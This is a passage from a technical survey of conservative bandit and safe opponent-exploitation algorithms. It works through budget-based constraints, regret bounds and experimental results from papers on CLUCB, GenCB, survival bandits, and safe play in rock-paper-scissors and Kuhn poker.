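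In the same problem, the new choice rule did slightly better than an agent that knew the true budget but could choose only between UCB's proposal and the default in each round. Poor budget accounting therefore explains only part of the reward that conservative algorithms lose, and even an agent that knows its budget exactly can gain from having more actions to choose from. In a further test with the third-best action as the default, the agent played something other than UCB's proposal or the default in about 39% of the first 5,000 rounds. The old rule would have played the default in all of those rounds.

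Letting the agent choose among all the safe candidates doesn't always increase its reward. In Cheng's simulations with new candidates in every round, doing so reduced default plays from 83.8% to 80.0% when the history contained only the default, but the average reward fell slightly. The agent's choices determine what data it collects, so a wider choice in one round can lead to less useful data later.

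Garcelon and colleagues also used Jester, a collection of joke ratings. They took 40 jokes that 19,181 people had all rated and summarised each joke by 35 features computed from the ratings. The agent had to learn which joke a new user liked best, with the tenth-best joke as the default and a tolerance of only 1%. Over 100 users and 100,000 rounds per user, CLUCB2 had less than half the regret of CLUCB. The features and preferences came from the ratings, but the rewards were simulated as a weighted sum of the features plus normal noise, so the linear model was correct by construction. A real user is also unlikely to give 100,000 ratings to a set of 40 jokes.

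### Checking the constraint every T rounds

A manager who looks at the accounts every few days may not mind what happens in between. Garcelon and colleagues therefore study a constraint that applies only after rounds T, 2T, 3T and so on. The agent can then spend slack before earning it, as long as it could still earn enough by the next checkpoint. If r rounds remain after the current one, it may play an alternative when

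(certified budget after the play) + αμ0·r ≥ 0.

The second term is what the default would add to the budget in the remaining rounds. If the agent plays the default, the budget rises by αμ0 and the second term falls by the same amount, so the sum doesn't change. The agent can therefore always reach the checkpoint safely by staying with the default. With T = 1, this is the usual test.

The agent can therefore explore for the first αT rounds, whatever the alternatives are worth. With T = 1,000 and α = 0.1, it could start with 100 worthless pages and make up the loss in the other 900 rounds, as in the earlier example of a constraint on the final total. But Zonlex has to accept that its total may be 45 below the floor partway through the period. With 1,000 visitors a day and bills to pay each evening, that might be acceptable.

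For long enough intervals, the constraint costs nothing at all. Suppose the regret of ordinary UCB over its first m rounds is at most C√m, for every m. By a checkpoint after m rounds, UCB has fallen at most C√m behind the default, and the constraint permits αμ0·m. Ordinary UCB therefore passes every checkpoint without checking its budget if

T ≥ (C/(αμ0))².

With C = √K and four pages, this is 1,600 rounds, or about 1.5 million with the constants in the usual regret bound for UCB.

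The theorem for the checkpoint version of CLUCB2 needs longer intervals because its proof uses only the first αT rounds, in which every action passes the test. The penalty starts to shrink once exploration in those rounds goes beyond the peak of the curve that determines how much the agent must save, and it disappears once the curve falls to zero. So αT, not T, has to reach order (d/(αμ0))², up to logarithms. For four features and the constants used earlier for CLUCB, the interval would have to be about 16 billion rounds before the penalty began to shrink.

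This is consistent with the earlier finding that constraining only the last round gives the same worst-case order of regret as constraining every round. The two terms of the lower bound, √(nK) and K/(αμ0), are equal when n is K/(αμ0)², which is the same 1,600 rounds. In longer runs √(nK), the regret from ordinary learning, is the larger term, so removing K/(αμ0) reduces the sum by less than half.

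The checkpoints need not be evenly spaced. If the agent knows the shortest possible interval, it can use that as T. If the intervals are random with a known distribution, it can use a length that they will exceed with high probability. But if the manager may inspect the accounts at any moment without warning, the agent has to satisfy the constraint in every round.

In simulations of 20,000 rounds with ten actions, Garcelon and colleagues varied T from 1 to the full run. The extra regret over ordinary UCB fell as checkpoints became rarer. It didn't reach zero even with a single checkpoint at the end, because the test still uses cautious estimates and can reject a harmless proposal. In the Jester experiment, the longest interval was 12,000 rounds, or 12% of the run. Regret again moved towards that of unconstrained linear UCB as the intervals grew, and the running total fell below the usual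 floor early in the run.

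## Guarantees on the rewards actually received

Conservative UCB and its successors mostly constrain the total of the mean rewards, which ignores random variation in the rewards received. An ICML referee objected in 2016 that this does not fit the Zonlex example, because a manager who needs cash cares about the money that comes in. The referee doubted that constraining the mean rewards was equivalent to constraining the rewards received.

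The rewards actually received are not guaranteed to stay above the floor, especially early in a run. Suppose each visitor to the default page clicks with probability 0.5, α is 0.1, and Zonlex never experiments. The expected number of clicks is then always above the floor, which is 90% of that number. After 100 visitors, the expected number is 50 and the floor is 45. The standard deviation is 5, so the actual number falls below the floor about 14% of the time. After 1,000 visitors, the floor is 50 clicks below the expected number and the standard deviation is only 16, so the chance of falling below the floor is under 0.1%.

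In their reply to ICML, Wu and colleagues defended the constraint on means with two arguments. First, it measures the algorithm's skill without the noise, which is also the usual reason for defining regret through means. Second, the manager has already accepted noisy returns under the default. The second argument is weaker for a new page whose rewards vary much more than the default's.

They added that a simple change to the budget would guarantee the rewards actually received, with an extra regret of order Δ0·L/(αμ0)². They promised to include this result, but the published paper covers actual rewards only for a different kind of problem, in which the rewards need not be random. The reply gives no derivation, but the square-root calculation used for Budget-Exploration leads to the same expression. Over m trials, bad luck can lower the total reward by about √(Lm). If exploration, apart from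 bad luck, adds αμ0 to the budget per round, the largest net loss is L/(4αμ0). Building up enough budget to cover that loss takes L/(4(αμ0)²) default rounds, and each adds Δ0 to the regret.

In the usual example, if we ignore constants, the extra term is 40L and the existing penalty, KL/(αμ0), is 80L. At a tolerance of 1%, the extra term is 4,000L and the existing penalty is 800L, so the noise would add a larger penalty than learning about the pages. This estimate is pessimistic, because successful exploration restores the budget by αμ0 + Δ0 per round. With a 1% tolerance, that rate reduces the extra term to about 190L.

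### The zero-reward test

A guarantee on realised rewards needs no confidence bounds if the default pays a known, constant amount and no reward is ever negative. In round t, the agent may play an alternative if

(all rewards received so far) ≥ (1−α)·μ0·t.

Otherwise it plays the default. The left side is the total the agent would have after the round if the alternative paid nothing, so the agent takes the risk only when even that outcome would keep its total at or above the floor. A default round is always safe, as before, so the realised total never falls below the floor. This guarantee holds with certainty, so it has no failure probability δ.

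Wu and colleagues gave this rule in 2016 for their problem without random rewards, and called it the "safe-playing strategy". Du and colleagues use it in GenCB, their general method for conservative bandits. GenCB records the default's rewards separately from those of the alternatives, but the sum is the same, so the test is too. In either version, any ordinary learning algorithm can propose the actions. Du and colleagues compare GenCB only with the part of the 2016 paper that constrains means, and don't mention that the paper already contained this test.

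Suppose Zonlex's default pays exactly 0.5 per visitor, perhaps under a fixed advertising contract, while the new pages earn 1 for a click and nothing otherwise. With α = 0.1, the agent makes its first trial in round 10, as under Conservative UCB. If the visitor clicks, the agent has earned 5.5 in total. The floor is 4.95 after round 11 and 5.4 after round 12, so the agent can try new pages in both rounds and stay above the floor even if both trials fail. Conservative UCB would still count the successful trial as zero and return to the default for nine rounds.

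The agent can therefore spend reward it gained by luck, which a constraint on means forbids. If the page in this example has a mean of only 0.1, the total of the means after round 11 is 4.7, below the floor of 4.95. So a guarantee on realised rewards doesn't imply one on means in every run, though it does in expectation because the noise has mean zero. Du and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, the lower bound of order K/(αμ0) still applies.

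### When the rewards need not be random

Wu and colleagues first analysed the test in the "adversarial" setting, where the alternatives' rewards can be any numbers between 0 and 1, even ones an opponent chose to make the algorithm do badly. Regret is now the gap between the agent's rewards and those of the best single action in hindsight.

The theorem assumes a learning algorithm whose regret after t rounds is at most R(t), for all t at once, with probability at least 1−δ. Combined with the zero-reward test, its regret after n rounds is at most R(n) + t₀, where t₀ is the last round t for which

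αμ0·t ≤ R(t) + μ0.

The proof bounds τ, the last round in which the agent plays the default. In the rounds where the learning algorithm chose the action, the agent earned at most R(τ) less than the default would have, because the default is one of the actions the algorithm is measured against. In the other rounds it played the default and lost nothing, so its total is at most R(τ) behind the default's. But the test failed in round τ, so the agent was behind by at least αμ0·τ − μ0, which is the tolerance minus the default's reward for one round. Together these bounds give αμ0·τ ≤ R(τ) + μ0. The test therefore never fails after t₀.

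If R(t) is about √(Kt), then t₀ is about K/(αμ0)², or 1,600 rounds for the four pages. The bound includes the maximum regret of 1 for each of these rounds, since an alternative might give a reward of 1 in exactly the rounds when the agent plays the default. It therefore has no factor Δ0. The denominator is squared, as in CLUCB's worst case, because the proof allows for the case where exploration yields no more reward than the default.

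The constants are again large. Wu and colleagues use an algorithm that Neu published in 2015, for which

R(t) = 7·√(Kt·ln K)·ln(4t²/δ).

With four pages and δ = 1/10,000, t₀ is about 260 million rounds. It doesn't depend on n, although the paper's corollary writes n inside the logarithm, which makes the penalty appear to grow.

With random rewards, Conservative UCB has a penalty of order K/(αμ0), ignoring logarithmic factors. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the larger penalty here comes from the algorithm, the proof or the problem itself.

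### When the rewards are random

Du and colleagues get a smaller penalty for random rewards because exploration then has a steady advantage over the default once the agent has found a better action. They also start from the last default round. If the agent has made m trials by then, the failed test gives

αμ0·T0 < (regret of the m trials) + (bad luck in the m trials) − (αμ0 + Δ0)·m + (1−α)μ0.

As with Budget-Exploration, the right side has a peak that doesn't depend on n, because the bad luck also grows more slowly than m. With UCB as the learning algorithm, the expected penalty is of order

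HΔ0 / (αμ0·(αμ0 + Δ0)) × [ ln( H / (αμ0·(αμ0 + Δ0)) ) ]²,

where H is the sum of 1/Δᵢ over the alternatives that are worse than the best one. For linear rewards, d² replaces H outside the logarithm, which matches the order of CLUCB's penalty. Du and colleagues also cover an agent that chooses a set of items in each round, such as a page of several recommendations.

The printed proof bounds the luck term as if the last default round were fixed in advance, but which round is last depends on the rewards. A standard result on random walks corrects this for the luck term. If the agent earned the best mean of 0.6 in every trial, its budget would rise by 0.15 per trial on average. The deepest dip caused by luck would then average at most 1/(8 × 0.15) = 0.83, however long the run, and 17 default rounds would cover that average.

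With the constants in the proof, the bound allows about five billion default rounds for the four pages. A rough calculation suggests that far fewer are needed. When UCB tries all four pages equally often, they earn 0.45 per round on average, which is also how much the floor rises each round, so at first the budget has to cover little except random variation in the rewards. Over 100 trials, this variation has a standard deviation of about 5, which the slack from 100 default rounds would cover. The idealised run of Conservative UCB needed 11,500 default rounds, or perhaps a quarter of that with limits suited to clicks.

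The experiments support this. Du and colleagues used a default action worth 0.7 and 24, 72 or 144 alternatives, with mean rewards evenly spaced from 0.8 down to 0.2. They ran each setting 50 times, with tolerances of 5%, 10% and 15%. GenCB had much lower regret than Conservative UCB, and its extra regret over ordinary UCB stopped growing after the early rounds. They found the same pattern with linear rewards, using five to nine features and tolerances of 1% to 3%. The paper shows the regrets only as curves.

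The settings explain much of the difference. At a tolerance of 10%, the floor rises by 0.63 per round and a default round adds 0.07 to the budget. An alternative picked at random earns 0.5 on average, so GenCB needs about two default rounds for one trial, while Conservative UCB needs nine for an early trial. Part of GenCB's advantage also comes from its different constraint, which lets it count lucky rewards toward its budget.

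Du and colleagues extend the test to a risk-averse agent, which scores rewards by ρ times their average minus their variance. This score must never fall below 1−α times the default's. Switching between actions with different means adds variance, so the test includes a safety margin of 2. Playing the default can rebuild this margin only if αρμ0 is greater than 2, in which case the extra cumulative regret doesn't grow with n, apart from logarithms. In the experiments, the default is worth 0.7, and one of the three weights, ρ = 10, fails this condition at all three tolerances.

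### What certainty depends on

If rewards can be negative, the agent has to save enough to cover the worst possible one. Suppose a new page can lead to a refund that costs 1. The first trial then requires savings of 1.45 instead of 0.45, or 29 default rounds instead of nine. If the noise is normally distributed, rewards have no lower bound, so no amount of saving gives certainty.

A default with random rewards causes a different problem. If the floor stays at (1−α)μ0t and the default's reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, an agent that plays the default in the first round has a 50% chance of ending that round below the floor. We could instead compare the agent's rewards with what the default would actually have earned, but the agent doesn't see the default's reward in rounds when it plays something else.

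Du and colleagues state in a footnote that, with a slight change to the test, their method still works if the default's reward varies within a known interval above zero. The natural change is to assume that the default would have given its maximum reward in every round where the agent chose an alternative. If the default gives 0.01 or 0.99 with equal probability, the floor then rises by 0.89 in each such round. Even the best page, with a mean reward of 0.6, falls short of that by 0.29 per visitor on average, while a default round adds only 0.05 to the budget on average. The agent would always need almost six default rounds for each play of the best page, so its regret would grow in proportion to n. To avoid this, the best action's mean must be higher than (1−α) times the default's maximum.

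A guarantee with high probability doesn't require such a pessimistic assumption, but it does require slack to cover random variation. Suppose a new page is exactly as good as the default, and visitors click on each with probability 0.5. After t visitors, the difference between the total clicks the two pages would have received has a standard deviation of √(t/2), which is about 7 after 100 visitors and 71 after 10,000. An agent that shows the new page will be behind about half the time, however good its algorithm. To keep up with the default's realised total in every round, it needs slack that grows at least like √t. The tolerance provides αμ0t, which is more than enough over a long run, but with α = 0.1 it takes about 800 visitors to reach two standard deviations.

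### A grant that can run out

Some agents have no default action with a guaranteed reward. They start with a fixed budget and must stop when it runs out, like an investor with limited capital or, in an example from *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024), a robot with limited energy. Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019), in *Open Problem*, named this the "survival bandit" problem. They asked how to define regret when the agent wants both high rewards and a low risk of ruin, whether guarantees for related problems carry over, and what strategy is best. *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined* (2021) proposed adding the expected loss from ruin to the usual regret.

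*The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) answers much of this for rewards of −1, 0 and 1. It leaves out the safe action that conservative bandits assume, because most of its intended applications, such as medical trials, don't have one. Without a safe action, every strategy risks ruin. If an action wins with probability p and loses with a smaller probability q, an agent that starts with a budget of B and always plays that action is eventually ruined with probability (q/p)^B.

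The safest action may not be the one with the highest mean. In one experiment, the first action wins with probability 0.5 and loses with probability 0.4, giving a mean of 0.1. The second wins with probability 0.1 and loses with probability 0.05, giving a mean of 0.05. With a starting budget of 9, the risk of ruin is 13% for the first and 0.2% for the second. A good agent would play the second until it had built up a reserve and then switch to the first, but it has to learn this while still at risk of ruin.

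Riou and colleagues prove that for every strategy, some other strategy earns more on some problem, by an amount proportional to n, because an agent ruined in the first few rounds loses all later rewards. They therefore look for strategies that no other strategy can beat on one problem without doing worse on another.

One way to limit the risk is to divide the starting budget among the actions and stop playing an action once it has lost its share. Ruin then requires every action to lose its share, so its probability is the product of the separate risks. The example also has a third action, which loses more often than it wins and is certain to lose its share. If each action gets three units, the risk of ruin is 0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1 = 6.4%. Riou and colleagues prove that any strategy with a lower risk than this one on some problem has a higher risk on another.

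However, an unlucky start can permanently rule out the best action. Riou and colleagues therefore restart the procedure, with larger shares, whenever the budget passes a multiple of cB², where they recommend setting c to about ln n. By then the budget allows more exploration. They compared the methods over 20,000 rounds, with 200 runs per method.

| Method | Runs ending in ruin | Average rounds survived |
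|---|---|---|
| UCB | 10% | 18,012 |
| Thompson sampling | 30% | 14,030 |
| UCB with separate shares | 5.5% | 18,907 |
| The same with restarts, c = 10 | 4.5% | 19,106 |
| The same with restarts, c = 1 | 8% | 18,408 |
| The same with restarts, c = 100 | 7.5% | 18,508 |

Thompson sampling, which plays each action with the probability that it is the best one given the data, is among the strongest methods when ruin is impossible. It did worst here because its random choices often led to early losses. The differences among the last four rows are probably due to chance. The theorem limits the risk to almost exactly 6.4% in all of them, and with 200 runs the observed share of runs that ended in ruin would typically vary by nearly two percentage points.

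The results for a harder problem in the appendix fit the theory less well. The formula gives a 40% risk of ruin, and UCB with separate shares was ruined in 40% of runs. With restarts, between 52% and 56% of runs ended in ruin, which is more than the theorem allows and too large a difference to put down to chance. The paper doesn't explain this excess.

### Spending an allowance to find the best action

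The fixed allowance in *SHPRR* can also run out, but it is meant for finding the best alternative, which the agent has to name at the end. Rewards along the way matter only because shortfalls below μ0 use up the allowance, and the experiment ends when none is left. The agent knows μ0 but can't play the default.

In each phase of the method, the agent tries the remaining alternatives in turn until less than 1 remains of that phase's allowance, then discards the worse half. A single trial can use at most μ0, which is no more than 1, so the agent never exceeds the allowance. This is the same worst-case reasoning as in the zero-reward test.

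Early trials lose the most reward, because the poor alternatives have not yet been eliminated. *SHPRR* therefore gives each phase a share of the allowance proportional to the number of remaining alternatives raised to a power between 0 and 1. For example, eight pages require three phases, which start with eight, four and two pages. A power of 0 gives each phase a third of the allowance, while a power of 1 gives them 57%, 29% and 14%. Anything a phase leaves unspent or earns back passes to the next one.

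The theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of choosing the wrong action, and this bound falls exponentially with the number of trials per action in the weakest phase. The theorem covers a variant that decides which actions to discard using only the current phase's data, whereas the tested algorithm uses all its data. There is no matching lower bound, because the usual proof techniques don't apply when good rewards can refill the allowance.

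The experiments compared the method with AT-LUCB and TTSPRT, two established methods for finding the best action. The table shows how often each succeeded in 500 runs on four artificial problems.

| Problem | *SHPRR*, best setting | AT-LUCB | TTSPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | 93% | 46% | 3% |
| Geom | 73% | 25% | 13% |
| Poly | 94% | 70% | 60% |
| OneSub | about 90% | 99.8% | about 90% |

In OneSub, one action is good and all the others are equally poor, so discarding actions doesn't much reduce how much of the allowance each trial uses. The comparison somewhat favours *SHPRR* because neither rival was designed for an allowance, and the experimenters stopped them when it ran out. An existing method that works in the same way but divides the allowance equally among the phases gives a fairer comparison. That method succeeded in 53% of runs on Trap, so using more of the allowance early accounts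 for most of the improvement there. The best power varied with the problem. A power of 0.5 did best on a dataset of advertising campaigns and two of three cartoon caption contests, with success rates of 53% to 72%, while 0.9 did best on the third contest.

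## Repeated play against an opponent

In a game, an action has no fixed mean reward, because its payoff depends on the opponent's move. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the agent can still use the minimax strategy as a safe default. A strategy gives the probability of choosing each move, and the minimax strategy has the highest worst-case average payoff, called the value of the game, v. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the minimax strategy is to play each move with probability 1/3, and v is 0.

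The natural floor is v per round, with no shortfall allowed. Default rounds can then add to the budget only if the opponent makes mistakes.

### Gifts

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move, stalling, which gives the agent 0.3 whatever the agent plays. A sensible opponent never stalls, so the game's value v is still 0, but each stall gives an agent playing minimax 0.3 more than that. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) call stalling a gift, meaning an opponent's strategy that is not a best response to at least one of the agent's minimax strategies.

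The agent can risk what it has received. After each round, it works out what its strategy would have earned on average against the move the opponent actually made, and adds the difference from v to its budget:

Z(t) = Z(t−1) + (average payoff of the agent's strategy against the opponent's move) − v.

In the next round, it may play any strategy whose worst-case average payoff is at least v − Z(t). Among these, it chooses the one that does best against its model of the opponent. Ganzfried and Sandholm call this rule "risk what you've won in expectation".

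In the run below, the agent's model predicts that the opponent will mostly play rock, so the agent shifts towards paper as far as the budget allows.

| Round | Budget before | Agent's rock / paper / scissors | Opponent's move | Average payoff | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | stall | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 33% / 63% / 3% | rock | +0.60 | 0.90 |
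| 4 | 0.90 | 5% / 95% / 0% | rock | +0.95 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 1.85 | 0% / 100% / 0% | scissors | −1.00 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 7.5% / 92.5% / 0% | scissors | −0.85 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | scissors | 0 | 0 |

One gift of 0.3 is enough for the agent to start taking risks. While the budget is small, the agent can risk all of it and win twice that amount if the opponent plays rock, which triples the budget. When the opponent switches to scissors, the agent loses the budget it has built up, but no more.

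The safety proof is by induction. If Z(t−1) is not negative, the strategy in round t earns at least v − Z(t−1) on average, so Z(t) is at least Z(t−1) − Z(t−1) = 0. Since Z(t) is the sum of the average payoffs minus v·t, the agent's expected total is never below v·t, whatever the opponent does. Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured in 2011 that no agent could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, but the later paper disproved this, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

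The budget has to count average payoffs because actual winnings may be luck. Suppose an agent plays one round of ordinary rock-paper-scissors with the minimax strategy and, if it wins, risks 1 by playing pure rock in the next round. It wins the first round a third of the time, and an opponent who plays paper then takes the 1 back. The agent's expected total is −1/3, although it only risked what it had won. The zero-reward test does the reverse, protecting the actual total and letting the agent risk winnings that came from luck.

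Ganzfried and Sandholm also proposed two less flexible rules. Under the first, the agent plays the full best response to its model whenever the budget covers the worst case, and a minimax strategy otherwise. In the run above, the agent would need a budget of 1 before it could play pure paper, so it would have gained nothing in rounds 3 and 4. Under the second, the agent saves until its budget covers the worst case for all the remaining rounds, then exploits until the end. This resembles BudgetFirst in reverse. If the opponent stalled in every tenth round and the agent always risked 1 per round when exploiting, it would start exploiting only in the last 3% of the game.

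### When the opponent gives nothing away

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. The minimax strategy earns exactly 0 on average against every move, so an opponent who always plays rock adds nothing to the budget. No other rule would help if the agent requires a floor of exactly v. The agent's expected total is 0 until it first departs from the minimax strategy. Some move beats the new strategy, and if the opponent plays that move once and then plays all three moves equally often, the agent's expected total stays below zero for good. Safe exploitation is therefore possible only in games where the opponent can give gifts.

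*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) calculates the exact tradeoff in trusting a prediction during a single round of matching pennies, a two-move game with payoffs of 1 and −1. An agent that gives weight λ to the best response to the prediction and 1−λ to the minimax strategy earns λ if the prediction is right, 1−λ less than the maximum. If the prediction is exactly wrong, the agent loses λ when the best response to the opponent's actual move would have won 1, a shortfall of 1+λ. The two shortfalls add up to 2, and no strategy can reduce one without increasing the other.

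One solution is to assume more about the opponent. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes an agent that keeps a set of strategies containing the opponent's real one with high probability, much like the confidence bounds of a bandit algorithm. Its expected payoff is then above the minimax payoff with high probability. But this assumes that past play is informative about the next move, and an opponent who played rock 500 times to set a trap would violate that assumption.

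The other way is to accept a small loss. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) had already used almost the same budget as Ganzfried and Sandholm, but with an allowance f(t) added every round. They recommend f(t) = β/t, where β is the difference between v and the lowest possible payoff. In rock-paper-scissors β is 1, so the agent starts with a budget of 1 and can follow its model completely in the first round. By the same argument as before, its expected total falls below v·n by at most the sum of the allowances, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds. The loss per round shrinks towards zero, as their theorem states, but Jeary and Turrini object that the agent isn't fully safe in a game of finite length.

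McCracken and Bowling tested the method on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors programming contest. In each test, one program used the method, and the 24 programs and a random player all played 1,000 games against each other. Each score is summed over all opponents and averaged over 50 tournaments. The last column shows the scores when Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, chose between the program's advice and a random move.

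| Program | Unmodified | With the budget | With Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine Powder (the winner) | 4,123 | 4,116 | 3,932 |
| RussRocker4 | 1,583 | 2,731 | 2,424 |
| Inocencio | −3,546 | 1,177 | 1,148 |
| Peterbot | −19,674 | 101 | −1,309 |

The budget significantly improved 15 of the 24 programs and significantly harmed none, while Hedge significantly harmed five of the stronger ones. The budget cut RussRocker4's loss to Iocaine Powder from 519 to 14 per match without reducing its winning margins against the weak programs. Hedge's guarantee allows a shortfall of about 74 in a match of this length, ten times the budget's 7.5. The budget sometimes hurt a program's results against particular opponents, as when it cut Knucklehead's winning margin over Peterbot from 803 to 279.

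### Poker

In poker, the agent sees what the opponent did with one hand of cards, but not what the opponent would have done with others, so it can't compute the budget exactly. For games where the players show their cards at the end, Ganzfried and Sandholm's solution is to take the opponent's moves with the revealed card as given and assume the worst case for the agent, a best response by the opponent, in every other situation. The resulting certified budget is, on average, no larger than the true one.

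Jeary and Turrini tested all three rules in Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker in which each player puts in £1, receives one card and may bet £1 more. They used a deck of six cards instead of the usual three, and the agent always moved first, which is a disadvantage. The value of the game to the agent is −£0.0611 per hand. The table gives average winnings in pounds per hand over 40,000 runs of 1,000 hands each.

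| Opponent | Minimax only | Exploit at the end | Exploit fully when covered | Risk what you've won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.141 | 0.172 | 0.202 | 0.270 |
| Slightly imperfect | −0.038 | −0.037 | −0.037 | −0.036 |
| Random for 100 hands, then a best response | −0.041 | −0.042 | −0.040 | −0.035 |
| Near-minimax | −0.061 | −0.061 | −0.061 | −0.061 |

Against a random opponent, the most flexible rule nearly doubled the agent's winnings. Against a slightly imperfect one it gained less than a fifth of a penny per hand, because such an opponent gives little away. In the third row, the opponent gives gifts for 100 hands and then tries to win everything back. The agent that waited until the end did slightly worse than one that never exploited, but still much better than the value of the game. (The printed test for this rule compares the budget with a negative number in games like this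 one, so it would always pass. The agent should compare its budget with the worst-case loss over the remaining hands.)

Nobody can compute an exact minimax strategy for full-sized poker, so Jeary and Turrini replace v with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy. They tested a crude strategy, computed for three cards and extended to six, with a worst-case payoff of −0.098 per hand. Against the random opponent, it won 0.036 per hand on its own and 0.481 with the most flexible rule, far more than the accurate strategy in the table. The lower worst case explains this, because every opponent who fails to punish the crude strategy fully adds to the budget. But it also weakens the guarantee, from −£61 to −£98 over 1,000 hands.

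*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) defends a similar relaxation, arguing that the traditional standard is too strict because computed strategies are exploitable anyway. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) drops the running budget and requires the worst case of every strategy, including those the agent plays only to gather information, to be within a fixed amount ρ of the starting strategy's. Because this constraint applies to each round separately, the agent needs no gifts to begin, but past winnings don't let it take larger risks, and a clever opponent could make it lose ρ in every round.

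### Keeping up with the default itself

An agent that risks its gifts can lose them. In the seven-round example, playing only the minimax strategy would have earned 0.3, while the exploiting agent finished with nothing. The exploiting agent's floor was v per round, not what the default would have earned against this opponent. Müller and colleagues point out that the proofs also don't show that the agent will win much from a weak opponent.

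A stricter aim is to never fall more than a constant below the default's actual total, however long the game, and still have regret of order √n against the best fixed strategy. If the agent sees what every action would have earned, it can do both with little added regret. Müller and colleagues credit results of this kind to several papers, including ones by Hutter and Poland in 2005, Even-Dar and colleagues in 2008 and Koolen in 2013. The method of Even-Dar and colleagues, called Phased Aggression, is like raising a bet only after winning.

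The agent runs a learning algorithm whose regret is at most R. It follows that algorithm with probability w, which starts at 1/R, and otherwise plays the default. The learning algorithm can fall at most R behind the default, so the agent falls at most wR = 1 behind it. In the version that Müller and colleagues adapt, a phase ends when the default has fallen 2R behind the best fixed strategy. The learning algorithm is at most R behind that strategy, so it must be at least R ahead of the default, and the agent has gained at least wR = 1 over the default. The agent then doubles w and restarts the learning algorithm.

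The agent can lose at most 2 in the next phase, then 4, then 8, while the completed phases have earned at least 1, 2 and 4. Before it risks 8, it has therefore gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, so its total loss against the default never exceeds 1. Each phase adds regret of order R against the best strategy, and w reaches 1 after about log₂R doublings, so the total regret is of order R·log R.

Even-Dar and colleagues also proved that the protection requires accepting some extra regret. Even with two actions and full information, any algorithm with regret of order √n against the better action must sometimes fall behind the average of the two by order √n.

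In rock-paper-scissors the agent sees the opponent's move, so it knows what every action would have earned. For 10,000 rounds, with payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives R = 74. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the default earns 0.5 less per round than paper, so each phase takes about 300 rounds. After seven phases, or about 2,100 rounds, the agent follows the learning algorithm completely. The agent can therefore exploit this opponent with a permitted loss of 1 over the whole run, while a perfectly safe agent could win nothing.

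### When the agent sees only its own payoff

In a bandit problem, the agent has to estimate what the other actions would have earned. To do this, Müller and colleagues divide each observed loss by the probability of playing the chosen action, and record zero for the others. If the agent plays paper with probability 0.2 and loses 1, it records a loss of 5 for paper. These estimates are right on average, but they can be very noisy when a probability is small.

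If the default is a single action, the early phases fail for this reason. With R in the hundreds, the agent would try each other action about once in a thousand rounds, so a single loss would be estimated at about a thousand. Lattimore's lower bound rules out any better estimate that would rescue the method. But if the default plays every action with probability at least p, and the agent follows the default at least half the time, no estimate exceeds 2/p. The phases then work almost as before, using estimated losses instead of real ones. Since the estimates are right on average, the bound of 1 on the loss relative to the default holds in expectation.

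The regret bound of order √n/p against the best strategy is not quite the best possible. Müller and colleagues prove that any algorithm with this protection has regret of order at least √(n/p) in long runs. Their proof uses a default that plays one of two actions nearly all the time, so the agent rarely sees whether the other is slightly better.

The missing information makes the method much slower. For rock-paper-scissors, p is 1/3, and over 10,000 rounds the theorem sets R at 445 instead of 74. Each phase against the opponent who always plays rock takes about 1,800 rounds, and nine phases would take 16,000. By the end of the 10,000 rounds, the agent would be following the learning algorithm only 7% of the time. In a run of a million rounds, the agent would follow the algorithm all the time after about 230,000 rounds.

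Many minimax strategies give some actions zero probability, so p is zero. The agent can then limit itself to the actions its minimax strategy uses. It keeps the protection, but it can't exploit the opponent's mistakes when doing so requires an excluded action.

Müller and colleagues extend the method to games with several moves and hidden information, where an agent normally sees only the path that play took. They tested it in Kuhn poker over 1,000 rounds, with five repetitions. Against an opponent who always bluffed with the lowest card, the minimax strategy won nothing. An ordinary learning algorithm lost money at first and then began to win. The new method started out like the minimax strategy, then won at nearly the best possible rate, and never had a net loss. With the theorem's value of R, the default would have had to fall more than 1,000 behind before the first phase ended, so the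 experiment presumably used less cautious settings.

### Defaults that cover the parts of every action

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* relaxes the condition on the default for actions made of several parts, such as a route made of roads or a page made of items. The agent sees the loss of each part it uses (semi-bandit feedback), so the default has to use every part with probability at least p, but not every combination. This condition is much easier to meet when there are thousands of combinations. Suppose a page shows two of three items, and the default shows items 1 and 2 half the time and items 2 and 3 the other half. It never shows 1 and 3 together, but the agent sees each of them in half of all rounds, so it can estimate the pair's total loss.

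The method, DUET, also doesn't require the length of the run in advance. Phased Aggression uses n to set R, whereas DUET starts with a small R and makes two checks after every round. If the learning algorithm has fallen more than R behind the best fixed action on the estimated losses, R was too small, so the agent doubles it and restarts with a smaller w. Otherwise, if the default has fallen more than 4R behind, the agent doubles w.

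The gains again offset the risks. When the second check ends a phase, the default is more than 4R behind and the learning algorithm is at most R behind, so the agent has gained more than 3wR. An unfinished phase can lose at most 2wR. Because wR doubles from one phase to the next, the gains cover all but 2L of the possible loss for each value of R, where L is the largest loss an action can incur in one round. The agent doubles R only about log n times, so its expected loss against the default grows like log n. For the page with three items, if each item's loss is at most 1, the theorem limits this expected loss to 76 after 10,000 rounds and 100 after a million. The constant guarantee of Müller and colleagues is stronger, but it requires a default that plays every action and a known n.

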